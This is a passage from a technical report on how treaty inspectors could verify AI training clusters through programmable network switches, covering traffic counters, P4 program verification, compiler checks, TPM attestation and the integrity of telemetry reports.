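The counter and the forwarding program have to share the same 12 or 20 stages. One stage can hold tables from both programs if neither table depends on the other's result, so the counter may not need three or four stages to itself. The two programs also share the switch's memory. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) gives typical totals of around 100 megabytes of ordinary memory and 10 megabytes of a specialized kind that can match many addresses with one entry. Counters for every pair of machines take 2.1 megabytes, and the addresses that identify the pairs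 take at least as much again. That is a small share of the total, but the compiler has to fit it into particular stages, which the forwarding tables may already have filled.

The host also changes its forwarding program from time to time, to fix an error or balance traffic differently. Each change creates a new combined program that both sides have to review and sign. Loading it causes the 50-millisecond interruption mentioned earlier, during which a Tofino 2 at full capacity would normally forward 80 gigabytes. Even brief link failures can disrupt training jobs whose GPUs all communicate with one another, according to work at Meta that Cankaya cites.

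A host could save most changes for planned maintenance, but a fix for a serious security flaw can't wait for several days of review. The agreement would need an emergency procedure, which a host could abuse to run an unreviewed program. One safeguard would be to let the host revert temporarily to an older combined program that both sides had already signed.

The inspector would have to review the complete program, not just the monitoring code, because the forwarding code could send some packets around the counter. Hosts and vendors may object, and the *P4Runtime Specification* acknowledges that some vendors keep their P4 source code private.

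The host's administrators control the switch. Wang and colleagues explain that commercial programmable switches accept new configurations only over an internal connection from the control plane's processor. This stops outsiders from reprogramming the data plane by sending it packets, but it does not protect the inspector from an administrator who controls that processor.

### Research on keeping programs apart

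Cloud companies have a related problem when several customers want to run their own programs on a shared switch. Wang and colleagues designed a system called Menshen to prevent one program from reading or changing another's data, using its memory or slowing it down. Menshen is also meant to let the owner update one program without interrupting the rest.

Menshen separates programs on a switch by giving each one a fixed part of the tables and registers. The switch can't run them in turn, as an ordinary computer can, because its pipeline stages never pause between packets. Some circuits, such as those that assemble the key for a table lookup, are too scarce to divide this way. For these, Menshen stores separate settings for each program and selects the right ones using a number in the packet's header.

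Menshen's compiler also rejects programs that could interfere with others. A program may not alter the shared traffic statistics, change the number that determines which program processes a packet, or send packets through the pipeline again.

Wang and colleagues built Menshen on two FPGA boards, one acting as a switch and the other as a network card. In one test on the switch board, three copies of a small program shared a 10-gigabit link, and reloading one did not affect the throughput of the other two. The network card reached 100 gigabits per second with packets of 256 bytes or more.

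| Property of Menshen | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs it can keep apart | Up to 32 |
| Pipeline stages | 5 |
| Table entries per stage, for all programs together | 16 |
| Extra area in the pipeline, from chip design software | 11.4 percent |
| Extra area for a whole switch chip | About 6 percent |

Wang and colleagues did not manufacture a chip, so they estimated the area with design software, assuming a clock speed of one gigahertz. The estimates show that isolation need not take up much chip area. But the prototype's tables are far smaller than a data center switch needs, and its design does not divide the capacity of the outgoing links among the programs.

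Menshen also does not quite fit the inspector's problem, because it normally assigns each packet to one customer's program, while a monitoring program has to count packets that belong to the host's forwarding program. An inspector's counter could instead go in Menshen's system program, which handles every packet before and after the customer's program and can keep shared statistics. However, Wang and colleagues assume that Menshen's own hardware and software are trustworthy and guard only against the packets and the customers' programs. A host that controlled the management software could still replace the counter.

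Commercial chips offer less than this. Tofino's compiler accepts one program per pipeline. Engineers can merge several programs into one before compiling, but changing any of them resets the whole switch, including pipelines whose programs have not changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a modified compiler could at least divide the tables and registers among the programs without new hardware, though changing a program would still reset the switch.

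Salsano, Mayer and colleagues (2025) confirm the gap in *Sharing GPUs and Programmable Switches in a Federated Testbed with SHARY*, which describes two Tofino switches that Italian research institutions share. They found that the chips do not protect users from one another's faults or excessive use of resources, whether accidental or malicious. Their system lets researchers reserve the switches for different times. An inspector's program could not take turns with the host's, because it has to count traffic whenever the network is running.

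### What the host has to fear

The host has good reasons to refuse an inspector's code. Cankaya considers a malicious inspector that wants to steal secrets, poison a training run or damage the cluster. A switch program could copy whole packets, including gradients and user data. It could also drop packets, either deliberately or because of a programming error, and occasional losses at one leaf switch could slow or stop an entire run.

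Even honest reports could help an adversary, because pair totals provide a map of jobs that a hostile government could use to choose targets for hacking or sabotage. Replacing the machines' addresses with hashes would offer little protection. Cankaya warns that an inspector could hash likely inputs and look for matches, and hashing 4,096 addresses would take a fraction of a second.

The parties can remove most of these dangers in how they design the program. It should be able to read headers and update its own counters, but not change a packet, choose its port or drop it. Reviewers could enforce this with rules like those in Menshen's compiler. The program should also send totals instead of packets. A fixed report format, with every field defined in advance, leaves little room for hidden data, and a rate limit on the outgoing connection restricts how much can leak if the other measures fail.

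The host can then check everything sent to the inspector. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspector's equipment computes hashes of a data center's outside traffic and sends them to the inspector over an optical fiber. A passive splitter on the fiber sends part of the light to the host, so the host receives every bit the inspector does. Other optical parts prevent the host from interfering with the inspector's branch. The host computes the same hashes from its own data and compares the two sets, so it does not have to trust the inspector's processors.

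The same method would work for traffic totals, which the host could compare with its own counters. It would be most useful when the reports come from the inspector's own switches. If they come from the host's switch, the host could log them there, but the splitter would give the host a copy that the inspector's code could not alter.

A splitter reveals a leak only after the data have left, so it deters an inspector that does not want to be caught but cannot stop one that needs to steal only a single small secret. The inspector's program could also hide messages in the order or timing of correct reports. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes sending reports in a fixed order and at fixed intervals, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues includes a device that resets the timing of the hashes.

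### An example of a limited report

Suppose the cluster of 4,096 GPUs runs three declared jobs. The 70-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example uses 2,048 GPUs, and a chatbot and an image generator use 1,024 each. Storage servers share the same network. The inspector wants to know whether the chatbot's GPUs are secretly taking part in the training run.

The inspector can use traffic totals for groups of machines instead of individual machines. The program can assign each packet to one of four sending groups by the leaf port where it arrived, and to one of four receiving groups by its destination address. It then adds the packet's length to one of 16 counters, one for each combination of sending and receiving group. A 17th counter covers traffic that matches no group. Together, the counters take up only 136 bytes on each leaf switch.

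Once an hour, each leaf sends its number, the report's number and the 17 running totals, rounded down to units of about a gigabyte. With eight bytes for each total and a 256-byte signature, a report has 400 bytes. The totals are cumulative, so small amounts of traffic eventually appear despite the rounding. Added up over all 64 leaves, the increase during one hour might look like this, in terabytes and with invented values except for the training traffic:

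| From | To training | To chatbot | To images | To storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,800 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Images | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Storage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The zeros between the training run and the chatbot are the most important entries. If the host added the chatbot's GPUs to the run as 32 more replicas, the ring would have to pass through both groups, and at least one replica on each side would send about 277 gigabytes to the other group at every step. With a step every 4.3 seconds, each of the two zeros would become about 232 terabytes per hour. Even if the host reduced its communication 10,000-fold, about 23 gigabytes per hour would remain, well above the amount that would round to zero.

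The report reveals much less about how the training works. The 14,800 terabytes depend on the size of the model and the number of steps per hour, so a model twice as large that took half as many steps per hour would produce the same figure. The inspector would learn roughly where each job runs, because every leaf reports separately, but not how long a step takes, which GPUs form a replica or which machines communicate most.

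All 64 leaves together send 25,600 bytes per hour, or about 57 bits per second. If the host limited the connection to 100 bits per second, malicious code using the whole connection would take about 355 years to send the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters. But it could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds, so the host cannot rely on the rate limit alone.

The host can close most of this gap by checking the contents of each report. It knows the switch and report numbers in advance and can compare every total with the exact count in the switch. If it tolerated an error of one unit in each total, malicious code could still hide 17 bits in each report, or 1,088 bits per hour across the cluster, which is enough for several keys. The host should therefore insist on exact agreement. Many signature methods also include a random number that could conceal data, so the parties should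 choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

The host could cheat too, by moving the chatbot's ports into the training group so that the forbidden exchange looked like ordinary training traffic. The signed configuration must therefore list the ports and addresses in each group, and the host must declare every change. The host could also pass compressed gradients through the storage servers, where 23 gigabytes per hour would be hard to notice among checkpoints of at least 140 gigabytes each. To detect that, the inspector would need more detailed records of storage traffic, and the host would have to reveal more about when it saves and loads its models.

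## How could an inspector check which program is running?

The hourly totals are evidence only if every leaf switch runs the agreed counter with the agreed table entries. A host that wanted to hide traffic between the chatbot and the training run could load a version of the counter that leaves those packets out. The switch's reports would still arrive on time, with valid signatures and the expected zeros. To rule this out, an inspector has to follow the program from its source code to the compiled file, then to the switch's ordinary processor and into the ASIC.

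### Does the source code do what the parties agreed?

The parties first need a description of the program's behavior that a computer can check. For the counter with 17 totals, they might specify that every packet from a server raises exactly one total by the packet's length, and that the program never alters or drops a packet.

Formal verification can prove that a program meets a requirement for every possible packet. It treats the header fields as unknowns in a logical formula, and software called a solver looks for any values that would violate the requirement. If the solver proves that there are none, the requirement always holds. Testing alone cannot establish this, because two 32-bit internet addresses allow 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

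*P4V* describes an early tool of this kind for P4. Foster (2020), one of its developers, explains how it works. An engineer adds the requirements to the program as assertions, and p4v translates the result into simpler code and then into a formula. The solver either confirms the assertions or returns a counterexample, which shows a packet, its route through the program and the assertion it violates. For example, if a programmer had forgotten to count packets with the newer IPv6 addresses, the counterexample would show an IPv6 packet.

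The program's behavior also depends on table entries that the control plane installs after the program is written. With p4v, engineers can state assumptions about those entries. *Aquila* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool, built at Alibaba, that can check a program with either one particular set of entries or any entries at all. An inspector would prefer the second check because it stays valid when the entries change.

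Tian and colleagues compared Aquila with their own reproduction of p4v, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Both tools looked for places where a program reads a header that the packet doesn't have.

| Program | Lines of code | Tables | Aquila, first error | Aquila, all errors | p4v, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple router | 131 | 4 | 0.01 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
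| Open-source switch program, without INT | 5,036 | 104 | 1.3 seconds | 5 minutes | 197 seconds |
| The same program, with INT | 5,599 | 120 | 1.4 seconds | 6 minutes | Out of memory |
| A switch vendor's program | 5,453 | 141 | 20 seconds | 21 minutes | Out of memory |
| Alibaba program for six pipelines | Over 2,000 | Over 120 | 41 seconds | 60 minutes | Out of memory |

These programs are as large as the forwarding program an inspector would have to add a counter to, so size is no longer a serious obstacle. But missing headers are a fairly simple kind of error, and checking a full set of requirements could take longer.

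Alibaba has used Aquila on a problem close to the inspector's. Its engineers had written a P4 program to sort and count incoming traffic, a job that servers had done before. Aquila found two errors in the program within a second. One erased information that other servers needed. The other came from copied code, where an engineer had forgotten to change some of the register assignments. A similar mistake in an inspector's program could add one group's traffic to another group's total.

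The solver can only check the requirements that people give it. About 90 percent of Alibaba's requirements were specific to a service, and Tian and colleagues found these much harder to write than general rules such as the one about missing headers. The host and the inspector should each draft requirements, because each will think of failures that the other overlooked.

Verifiers also contain errors. Tian and colleagues found tens of errors in Aquila by comparing its interpretation of a program with that of a separate tool. Two parties that distrust each other could make the same kind of comparison using different verifiers.

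A proof about the P4 code also omits the parts of the chip that P4 does not describe, including the circuits that copy packets and generate new ones. The monitoring program needs these circuits to send its reports. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* models several of them for Tofino and proves that a packet sampler works correctly from a packet's arrival to its departure. This proof is close to what an inspector would need, although a sampler is much smaller than a complete forwarding program.

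If the host later changes how its program reads headers, Leenen's tool Octopus could limit the new review. It checks whether two P4 parsers are equivalent and produces a certificate that the inspector could verify without trusting the host's copy of the tool. Sonchack, Zave and Rexford (2026) argue that verification works best when a language includes it from the start, and that existing data plane languages still fall short of this.

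Tests remain useful because they can run on the actual switch. *P4Testgen* (Ruffy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that generates them automatically. It works through the possible paths in a program, creates a packet for each and calculates what the switch should send out. The researchers used it to confirm 25 bugs in the software that prepares programs for Tofino and for BMv2, the reference switch that runs entirely in software. Such bugs can introduce faults into a program even when its source code is correct.

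### Does the compiled file match the source?

A compiler error could make a switch miscount even if both parties had approved the source code. For *Gauntlet*, Ruffy, Wang and Sivaraman (2020) spent eight months looking for bugs in the open-source P4 compiler, P4C, and in the parts that produce programs for BMv2 and Tofino, and found 96. In 62 cases the compiler crashed, which left no faulty program to load. The other 34 were more dangerous because the compiler finished normally but produced a program that behaved differently from its source.

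Gauntlet generates random P4 programs and compiles them with P4C, which rewrites each program in many small steps. Gauntlet turns the versions before and after each step into formulas, and a solver checks whether the two versions treat any given packet the same way. This cannot always be decided for languages such as C, but it could be for P4, because P4 at the time had no pointers and no loops outside the parser.

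Barefoot's Tofino compiler was closed-source, so Gauntlet could not examine its intermediate steps. It could only calculate the correct output for selected packets and compare that with the compiled program's output. This finds fewer errors than examining the intermediate steps, and even that method was never meant to find every error.

The 96 bugs were in the compilers as they stood in 2020. Developers had fixed 54 of them by the time the paper appeared, and P4C's maintainers added Gauntlet to the checks that run automatically when someone changes the compiler. The Tofino compiler has been in the same public code repository as P4C since January 2025, according to Chatterjee. Researchers could now extend the step-by-step comparison to the Tofino compiler, though they would first need a precise description of Tofino's instructions.

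Comparing the files that each side compiles from the source works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Compilers often prevent this by accident. They may write the date or a folder name into the file, or choose randomly when assigning tables to stages. With an open compiler, the parties can find and remove these causes.

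Identical files don't prove that the compiled program does what its source says. If the compiler has an error, both sides will get the same faulty file. The compiler is also a compiled program, so someone could have altered it to insert code that appears in neither its own source nor the switch program's. The two sides can reduce the risk of tampering by each building the P4 compiler from its public source with a different general-purpose compiler.

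Gall (2025), in *TOFINO is now open source !*, reported from a discussion among developers that the open-source release of Tofino's software supported only the software model of the chip. The board support package, which adapts the software to a particular physical switch, was still closed. Loading a program into a real switch therefore still required closed code as of January 2025.

### Did the switch start the approved software?

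The compiled file then goes to the switch's ordinary processor, which loads it into the ASIC. If the host has altered the operating system on that processor, the approved file may never reach the ASIC. Two established techniques deal with the operating system.

With secure boot, each piece of software checks the digital signature on the next before starting it, which blocks software that the holder of the signing key has not approved. But the host may hold that key, particularly if it builds its own version of SONiC, and in that case secure boot does not protect the inspector.

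Measured boot doesn't prevent anything from starting but keeps a record of what did. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a small protected processor that stores secret keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM calculates

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

If the host replaces the program that loads the operating system, the register takes a different value, and no program that starts later can in practice restore the expected one. The register resets only when the switch restarts.

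Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, apply this to switches and routers. Their document is RFC 9683, which the IETF published as guidance rather than as a standard. An inspector who used it would proceed as follows:

1. While the switch starts, each stage hashes the next one, extends a register and adds a line to a log.
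2. The inspector sends the switch a new random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The TPM signs the random number and the register values with a key that never leaves it. This signed statement is called a quote.
4. The inspector recalculates the register values from the log. If they match the quote, the log is genuine.
5. The inspector compares each hash in the log with a list of approved ones, called reference values.

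A valid quote is of little use if it comes from the wrong switch, so Fedorkow and colleagues require a certificate, signed by the manufacturer, that links the TPM's keys to the switch's serial number. The inspector would still have to visit the data center to check that the switch with that serial number is the one connected to the servers in question.

This procedure has three limits that matter to an inspector. The code that makes the first measurement cannot be checked by measuring it, and if that code is not genuine, none of the later measurements can be trusted. The document allows for measuring programs that Linux launches after startup, but it leaves out continuous checks on software already running in memory. It also leaves out devices that the customer assembles from several vendors' parts. That could exclude the switches of a large cloud company that buys Celestica hardware with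 a Broadcom chip and installs its own software.

RFC 9683 also assumes that a network's owner wants to know whether someone has tampered with its equipment. In an inspection, the owner is the one suspected of tampering and can open the equipment at any time.

Some AI network equipment already supports attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip and several generations of network cards. For the older NVLink switches in GB200 racks, NVIDIA says the signed measurements cover the configuration of an FPGA, the programs that load the operating system, some startup settings, and the firmware of the switch chip, management controller and main processor, but it does not list forwarding tables.

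### Is the approved program in the ASIC, and is it still there?

Attestation of the processor does not show which program the ASIC is running. Software on the processor writes the compiled program into the ASIC, which does not boot from a signed disk of its own. That software then adds, changes and deletes table entries for as long as the switch runs. A switch could start with genuine software, produce a valid quote and then receive a different data plane program a minute later.

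The simplest remedy would be for the operating system to hash the program and every table entry before writing them to the chip, and extend a TPM register each time. But a switch that made ten changes per second would add 864,000 lines a day to its log, and the inspector would need every line to check the quote. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend using separate registers for rare, important events and for frequent, routine ones. The monitoring program and its list of groups could have their own register, which would change only when a job started or stopped. Forwarding entries could use another, but the inspector could not ignore it entirely, because forwarding entries can make packets bypass a counter.

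Even then, the software that writes the entries also records them. If the host took control of that software after startup, it could record the approved entry and write a different one. Measuring programs as they launch might reveal an unfamiliar one, but not a change the host made in the memory of a program already running.

#### Testing the entries in place

*Detecting Manipulation to Table Rules in the Programmable Data Planes* (K, Sree and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that uses a malicious library placed between the P4Runtime software on a switch and the driver for the chip. When the network's central controller sent a table entry with the number 456, the library changed the number to 123, which let an attacker past a firewall. Such a library can also falsify the answer when the controller reads the table back. The encryption that protects P4Runtime messages did not prevent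 the attack, because it ends before the messages reach the driver.

Their defense, P4TVal, tests the data plane directly instead of relying on the software above it. After each update, the controller sends a test packet whose headers match the new entry. The data plane handles it like any other packet, records which action it applied and with what values, and returns the result. A code calculated with a secret key protects the messages in both directions, so the operating system cannot change them undetected. In the demonstration, the test packet came back with the value 123, and the controller raised an alarm.

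An entry that matches one exact value needs one test. An entry for a range of values needs four tests, one at each end and one just outside each end. If someone changes an approved range of 50 to 100 to 60 to 120, for example, the test packet with the value 50 no longer matches. An entry for a block of internet addresses needs at least three tests.

K and colleagues measured the cost on a Tofino switch running a simple forwarding program:

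| Measure | Without P4TVal | With P4TVal |
|---|---|---|
| Table updates per second, one after another | 1,360 | 586 |
| Time for each update | 0.71 milliseconds | 1.77 milliseconds |
| Use of the chip's hash units | 0% | 15.3% |
| Extra delay for each packet | None | About 50 nanoseconds |

The delay is small, and running the tests in parallel would reduce the loss of update speed to about 30 percent. Large programs are a bigger problem because P4TVal has to carry the values of all possible actions along with the packet, and 80 such values used all the available space. K and colleagues suggest compressing the values but had not yet done so.

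P4TVal's assumptions fit an inspection badly because they cover an intruder who alters genuine updates but not one who adds new entries. If an approved entry puts a block of 256 addresses in the chatbot group, a host could add a more specific entry that moves one address in the middle to the training group, and tests at the ends of the block would still succeed. The inspector could catch this by testing every declared address. In a cluster of 4,096 GPUs, that would take four or five seconds per switch at P4TVal's speed.

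The secret key is harder to protect. P4TVal assumes that the controller and the data plane share a key that no adversary can read, and it stores that key in a register on the chip. The control plane can normally read such registers, so a host that owned the switch could copy the key and calculate the right answers in software. The code that protects the messages is only 32 bits long, and P4TVal calculates it with a method designed to catch accidental errors, which is weak against deliberate forgery. Finally, P4TVal assumes that the data plane program can be trusted, but the inspector is trying to find out whether that program is the approved one. A replacement could recognize test packets, answer them correctly and miscount all other packets.

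#### Building attestation into the data plane

A more thorough solution is for the switch to produce evidence of which program it is running, in a way that neither the program nor the control plane can tamper with. *A Case for Remote Attestation in Programmable Dataplanes* (Sultana, Shands and Yegneswaran, 2023) took the idea from a spying case in Greece known as the Athens Affair. Someone had secretly modified programmable telephone equipment to turn on its wiretapping functions and listened to the prime minister and at least 100 other senior officials. The operator found out only because a later upgrade caused a visible fault.

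Sultana and colleagues propose, as one use of attestation, auditing the state of a network over a period of time, which is close to what an inspector would want. They also stress that attestation can establish which program processed a packet, but not whether that program is correct. It would therefore supplement the earlier checks on the source and the compiler, not replace them.

*Testbed Evaluation of an Attestation-Capable, Programmable Software Switch*, by Wolosewicz, Shyamkumar and Sultana, presents a working version based on BMv2. The switch creates evidence of its configuration and places it in an optional part of the IPv6 header, where devices further along the path can read it. A malicious P4 program cannot change the evidence. According to FABRIC, the research network on which they tested the switch, early versions sometimes produced packets that the receiving computers could not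 read, and using the IPv6 field solved this.

The design works in the prototype, but BMv2 runs on an ordinary computer. To do the same in an ASIC, the manufacturer would have to add circuits that read the loaded program and tables, hash them and sign the result with a key that the control plane cannot reach. For existing chips, Illinois Tech describes another prototype in which programmable network cards regularly query the configuration of an unmodified switch. This requires no new switches, but the switch's own software answers the queries, so a dishonest host could falsify the answers as K and colleagues' library did.

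Attestation is further along on network cards than on switches. *TNIC* (2025) describes a card with an attestation unit in the hardware path between its RoCE circuits and the server's memory. The unit adds a certificate to each outgoing message and checks the certificate on each incoming one. The developers formally verified the protocol by which a remote party confirms what the card is running. If the parties put the byte counter on such cards, each card could both count the bytes and sign the totals, though the limits of monitoring with network cards would still apply.

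Checking which program a switch is running is still an open problem. The research review *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025) lists integrity checks for loaded programs and table entries among the areas that still need work, along with verification against an attacker who controls the programmable device, as a hostile host would.

#### How often to check

Better evidence from the chip would still show only which program was running at the moment of the check. Sultana and colleagues give an example with two monitoring programs, in which an attacker uses a modified program to give a false answer, then restores the original before anything inspects it. A host could do the same with a data plane program, though each swap would briefly interrupt traffic.

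Checks at random times make it risky for a host to run a forbidden program between inspections. If checks average one per hour, a host that runs the program for ten minutes has an 85 percent chance of avoiding detection, but one that runs it for six hours has a chance of about one in 400. Hidden training that lasted weeks would need the forbidden program almost all the time, so hourly checks would be more than enough, as long as the host could not forge the answers. A signed counter in the chip that rises with every program load would be better, because it would reveal even a brief replacement.

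### Who holds the signing keys?

All this evidence relies on signatures, whose value depends on who controls the keys. One key certifies that a TPM or switch chip is genuine, another signs the list of approved software hashes, and secure boot uses a third. Both parties must sign the data plane program and its entries.

In RFC 9683, the manufacturer normally provides both the certificate and the reference values. NVIDIA's certificates also lead back to an authority that NVIDIA runs. This works for a company that wants to know whether its equipment is genuine, but less well for a treaty, because Intel, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA are all American. If a Chinese inspector checked a data center in the United States, the American government might be able to order the manufacturer to certify an altered switch or sign a modified version of its software, so the inspector could trust the certificate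 little more than the host's own word. An American inspector checking a Chinese data center with the same switches might accept the certificate, but the host would worry that the manufacturer had given the inspector a backdoor. If the manufacturer were Chinese, the two countries' positions would be reversed.

The parties can remove part of this dependence. Fedorkow and colleagues let the party doing the checking choose whom to trust, and allow reference values from other sources. If the switch runs an open-source operating system such as SONiC, each side could compile it and calculate the approved hashes itself. Fedorkow and colleagues also allow an administrator to add local keys beside the manufacturer's. Before a switch went into service, both governments could watch it generate a new key and each sign a certificate for it. Neither government could then certify a substitute switch alone.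 But the manufacturer would still have designed the circuits that generate and store the key, and joint certificates would not protect against altered chips.

All the other checks depend on roots of trust, which can also fail. Their firmware can contain errors, manufacturers can lose control of their keys, and someone with the hardware and enough time may be able to extract a secret or interfere with a measurement. Attestation protocols can be faulty too. Sardar (2026) reported in July that three draft protocols for attestation over encrypted connections shared a vulnerability. Those drafts are not specific to switches, but they show that attestation protocols are still changing.

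If a manufacturer's main key leaked, the inspector could no longer trust quotes from any switch that depended on it, so an agreement needs a procedure for replacing keys. It also needs a procedure for firmware updates, because they change the hashes. The inspector would have to review each update and approve new reference values before the host installed it. Otherwise, every updated switch would appear to violate the agreement.

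| Step | What the inspector can establish | Tools | On whose word it rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program meets the written requirements for every packet and any table entries | Formal verifiers such as Aquila, with tests from P4Testgen | Both parties' reviewers and the verifier's developers. Either side can repeat the check |
| Compiled file | The file came from the approved source, with no known compiler error | Reproducible builds, and compiler checks such as Gauntlet | The compiler's developers, or the vendor if the compiler is closed |
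| Switch startup | A particular switch started the approved operating system | Measured boot and signed TPM quotes | The manufacturer, and whoever supplies the reference values |
| Program and entries in the ASIC | On current switches, only that tested entries gave the right answers at the time | Test packets such as P4TVal's. Attesting switches exist only as software prototypes | Largely the host, whose software loads the chip and can normally read its registers |

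## What if the switch or its reports are false?

The *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* defines the source, the transit hop and the sink each as "a trusted entity" and places them under one administration. That is reasonable for a company monitoring its own network, but in an inspection the party under suspicion owns all these devices.

Telemetry can mislead an inspector in three ways. Someone may alter a correct report between the switch and the collector, a switch may send a false report, or traffic may take a path where no device reports it. Cryptography works well against altered reports but does little about false reports or missing traffic. To detect those, the inspector needs other measurements to compare with the telemetry.

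### Protecting reports on the way to the inspector

INT 2.1 has no built-in way to detect tampering, but the IETF is developing one for IOAM, a similar format. *Implementing and Evaluating IOAM Integrity Protection* (Iurman and Donnet, 2024) points out that IOAM measurements travel in plain text, so devices along the path can change them. *Integrity Protection of In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Data Fields* (Brockners, Bhandari et al., 2026) describes a method that detects such changes but does not try to prevent them, because any device that forwards a packet can also rewrite it.

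The method uses AES-GMAC, which calculates a 16-byte tag from some data, a secret key and a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. Without the key, nobody can calculate the right tag for altered data. Each switch has its own key. For a packet that travels from leaf 4 through spine 2 to leaf 11, the switches calculate

tag 1 = GMAC(leaf 4's key, nonce, header fields and leaf 4's data)

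tag 2 = GMAC(spine 2's key, nonce, tag 1 and spine 2's data)

tag 3 = GMAC(leaf 11's key, nonce, tag 2 and leaf 11's data)

Each new tag replaces the previous one, so the packet carries only one. A computer that has all three keys, called the validator, repeats the calculation and compares its result with tag 3. If spine 2 had changed or deleted leaf 4's measurements, the result would not match the tag. The nonce includes a counter, so the validator can also recognize an old record that someone has attached to a new packet.

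The nonce, the tag and a short description add 32 bytes to the packet, as much as the first six INT items add at one switch. The processing is a bigger problem, because every switch that adds data must calculate a tag for each packet and make sure it has not used the nonce before. Brockners and colleagues warn that this could overload equipment, and suggest limiting IOAM to part of the traffic.

Yoo and Chen (2021), in *Secure Keyed Hashing on Programmable Switches*, ran a keyed calculation simpler than GMAC on a Tofino chip and processed 67 million 32-byte inputs per second. A fully loaded 51.2-terabit switch forwards about 23 times as many packets per second, even with 4,096-byte packets. Chen (2020), in *Implementing AES Encryption on Programmable Switches via Scrambled Lookup Tables*, ran AES, the encryption method GMAC uses, on Tofino at 10.9 gigabits per second. That is about 85 million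 16-byte blocks per second, and GMAC needs at least one block per packet, plus multiplications that a Tofino stage cannot do directly.

Dedicated circuits are much faster. Xsight's E1 network card can apply AES-GCM, the encryption method that includes GMAC, at 800 gigabits per second. A switch manufacturer could therefore probably build the method into a new chip, but there is little evidence yet of how it would perform. Iurman and Donnet discussed five alternatives to the IETF's method and measured three of them, but they did so in the Linux kernel rather than in a switch ASIC.

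The standard is also unfinished. In March 2026, the draft by Brockners and colleagues was before the IETF committee that approves standards, and the July revision was still a draft. The draft does not protect against someone who removes the whole IOAM header or delays packets to imitate congestion. It also does not cover reports that switches send separately to a collector, which an inspector would probably want because they don't alter the training packets.

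A switch's reports are easier to authenticate if they contain totals. In the earlier example, each of 64 leaf switches sends one 400-byte report per hour, so its ordinary processor has to produce only one signature per hour. Authentication is demanding mainly when every packet needs its own tag.

Public-key signatures also work better than GMAC when the two parties distrust each other. GMAC uses the same key to create and check a tag, so the validator could forge any record it checks. If the inspector ran the validator, the host could dismiss an incriminating record as a forgery. A public-key signature lets the inspector check reports without being able to forge them.

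### Why a signature does not make a report true

Suppose leaf 4 forwards 90 terabytes in an hour and reports 60. It can still sign the false total. The signature shows only that someone with the switch's key signed the number and that nobody has changed it since. Brockners and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised switch can forge its own data but cannot impersonate another switch.

Attestation can provide evidence of which software produced the number, but it depends on the integrity of the chip that generates it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during its design or manufacture. They recommend combining several, since none is sufficient alone. Cankaya and colleagues list threats from the survey, including malicious circuit designs from outside suppliers, very small changes to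 the silicon, and the substitution of a different chip inside the package, none of which a software update can repair.

In an overview of a complete verification system, Cankaya concludes that each party should distrust any chip not made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it. Under this rule, a Chinese inspector could not rely on an American switch, and an American inspector could not rely on an American-designed chip made in a foreign factory. Inspectors would have to treat reports from the host's switches as claims to be checked.

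Even an honest host's switches can malfunction or give false reports. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) studies silent faults, which slow a training network without leaving a clear sign in the switches' telemetry. For example, corrupted data in a switch's forwarding table memory can make the switch drop packets without warning. The paper notes that a hardware fault can also make the counters incorrect.

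When switches spread packets over many paths, one faulty link can slow many jobs. In a two-layer network of 64-port switches, a single link from a spine to a leaf is 0.05 percent of all links, but it carries about 3 percent of the packets in every large flow to that leaf. A fault can also make the totals at the link's two ends disagree, so an inspector who treated every disagreement as cheating would soon accuse an honest host.

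### Comparing the switches with one another

Two checks make it harder to falsify a single switch's totals. The bytes sent into a cable should equal the bytes received at the other end, and the bytes that enter a switch should equal those that leave it plus those it discards.

The table below applies these rules to one hour of traffic from servers on leaf 4 to servers on leaf 11. All of it passes through spine 2, and each leaf has one 400-gigabit link to the spine. The figures are in terabytes.

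| Where the bytes are counted | True reports | Only leaf 4 is false | All three switches are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 4, from its servers | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Leaf 4, to spine 2 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Spine 2, from leaf 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Spine 2, to leaf 11 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Leaf 11, from spine 2 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Leaf 11, to its servers | 90 | 90 | 60 |

If only leaf 4's reports are false, its totals still agree with each other, but the totals reported at the two ends of its cable to spine 2 differ by 30 terabytes, so the inspector knows which cable to examine. The totals do not prove which end is wrong, although leaf 4 is more likely because leaf 11 agrees with spine 2. Counters on the servers' network cards would provide another comparison.

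The inspector has to allow for some innocent differences. If the switches use INT-MD, each one can add 32 bytes to a packet, so the byte totals for 4,096-byte packets rise by about 0.8 percent at every switch. The sending end may also count corrupted packets that the receiving end leaves out. Clock errors matter less. This link carries an average of 25 gigabytes per second, so reading its two ends a millisecond apart would produce a difference of about 25 megabytes, which would not grow from hour to hour if the totals are cumulative.

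Krebs and colleagues criticize systems that collect counters centrally for this kind of comparison, because the communication and synchronization overhead grows with the size of the network and the frequency of updates. They want to find faults within one training step, but an inspector can work much more slowly. The example cluster of 4,096 GPUs has 4,096 links between leaf and spine switches. Hourly totals for both directions at both ends of each link come to 16,384 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes per hour.

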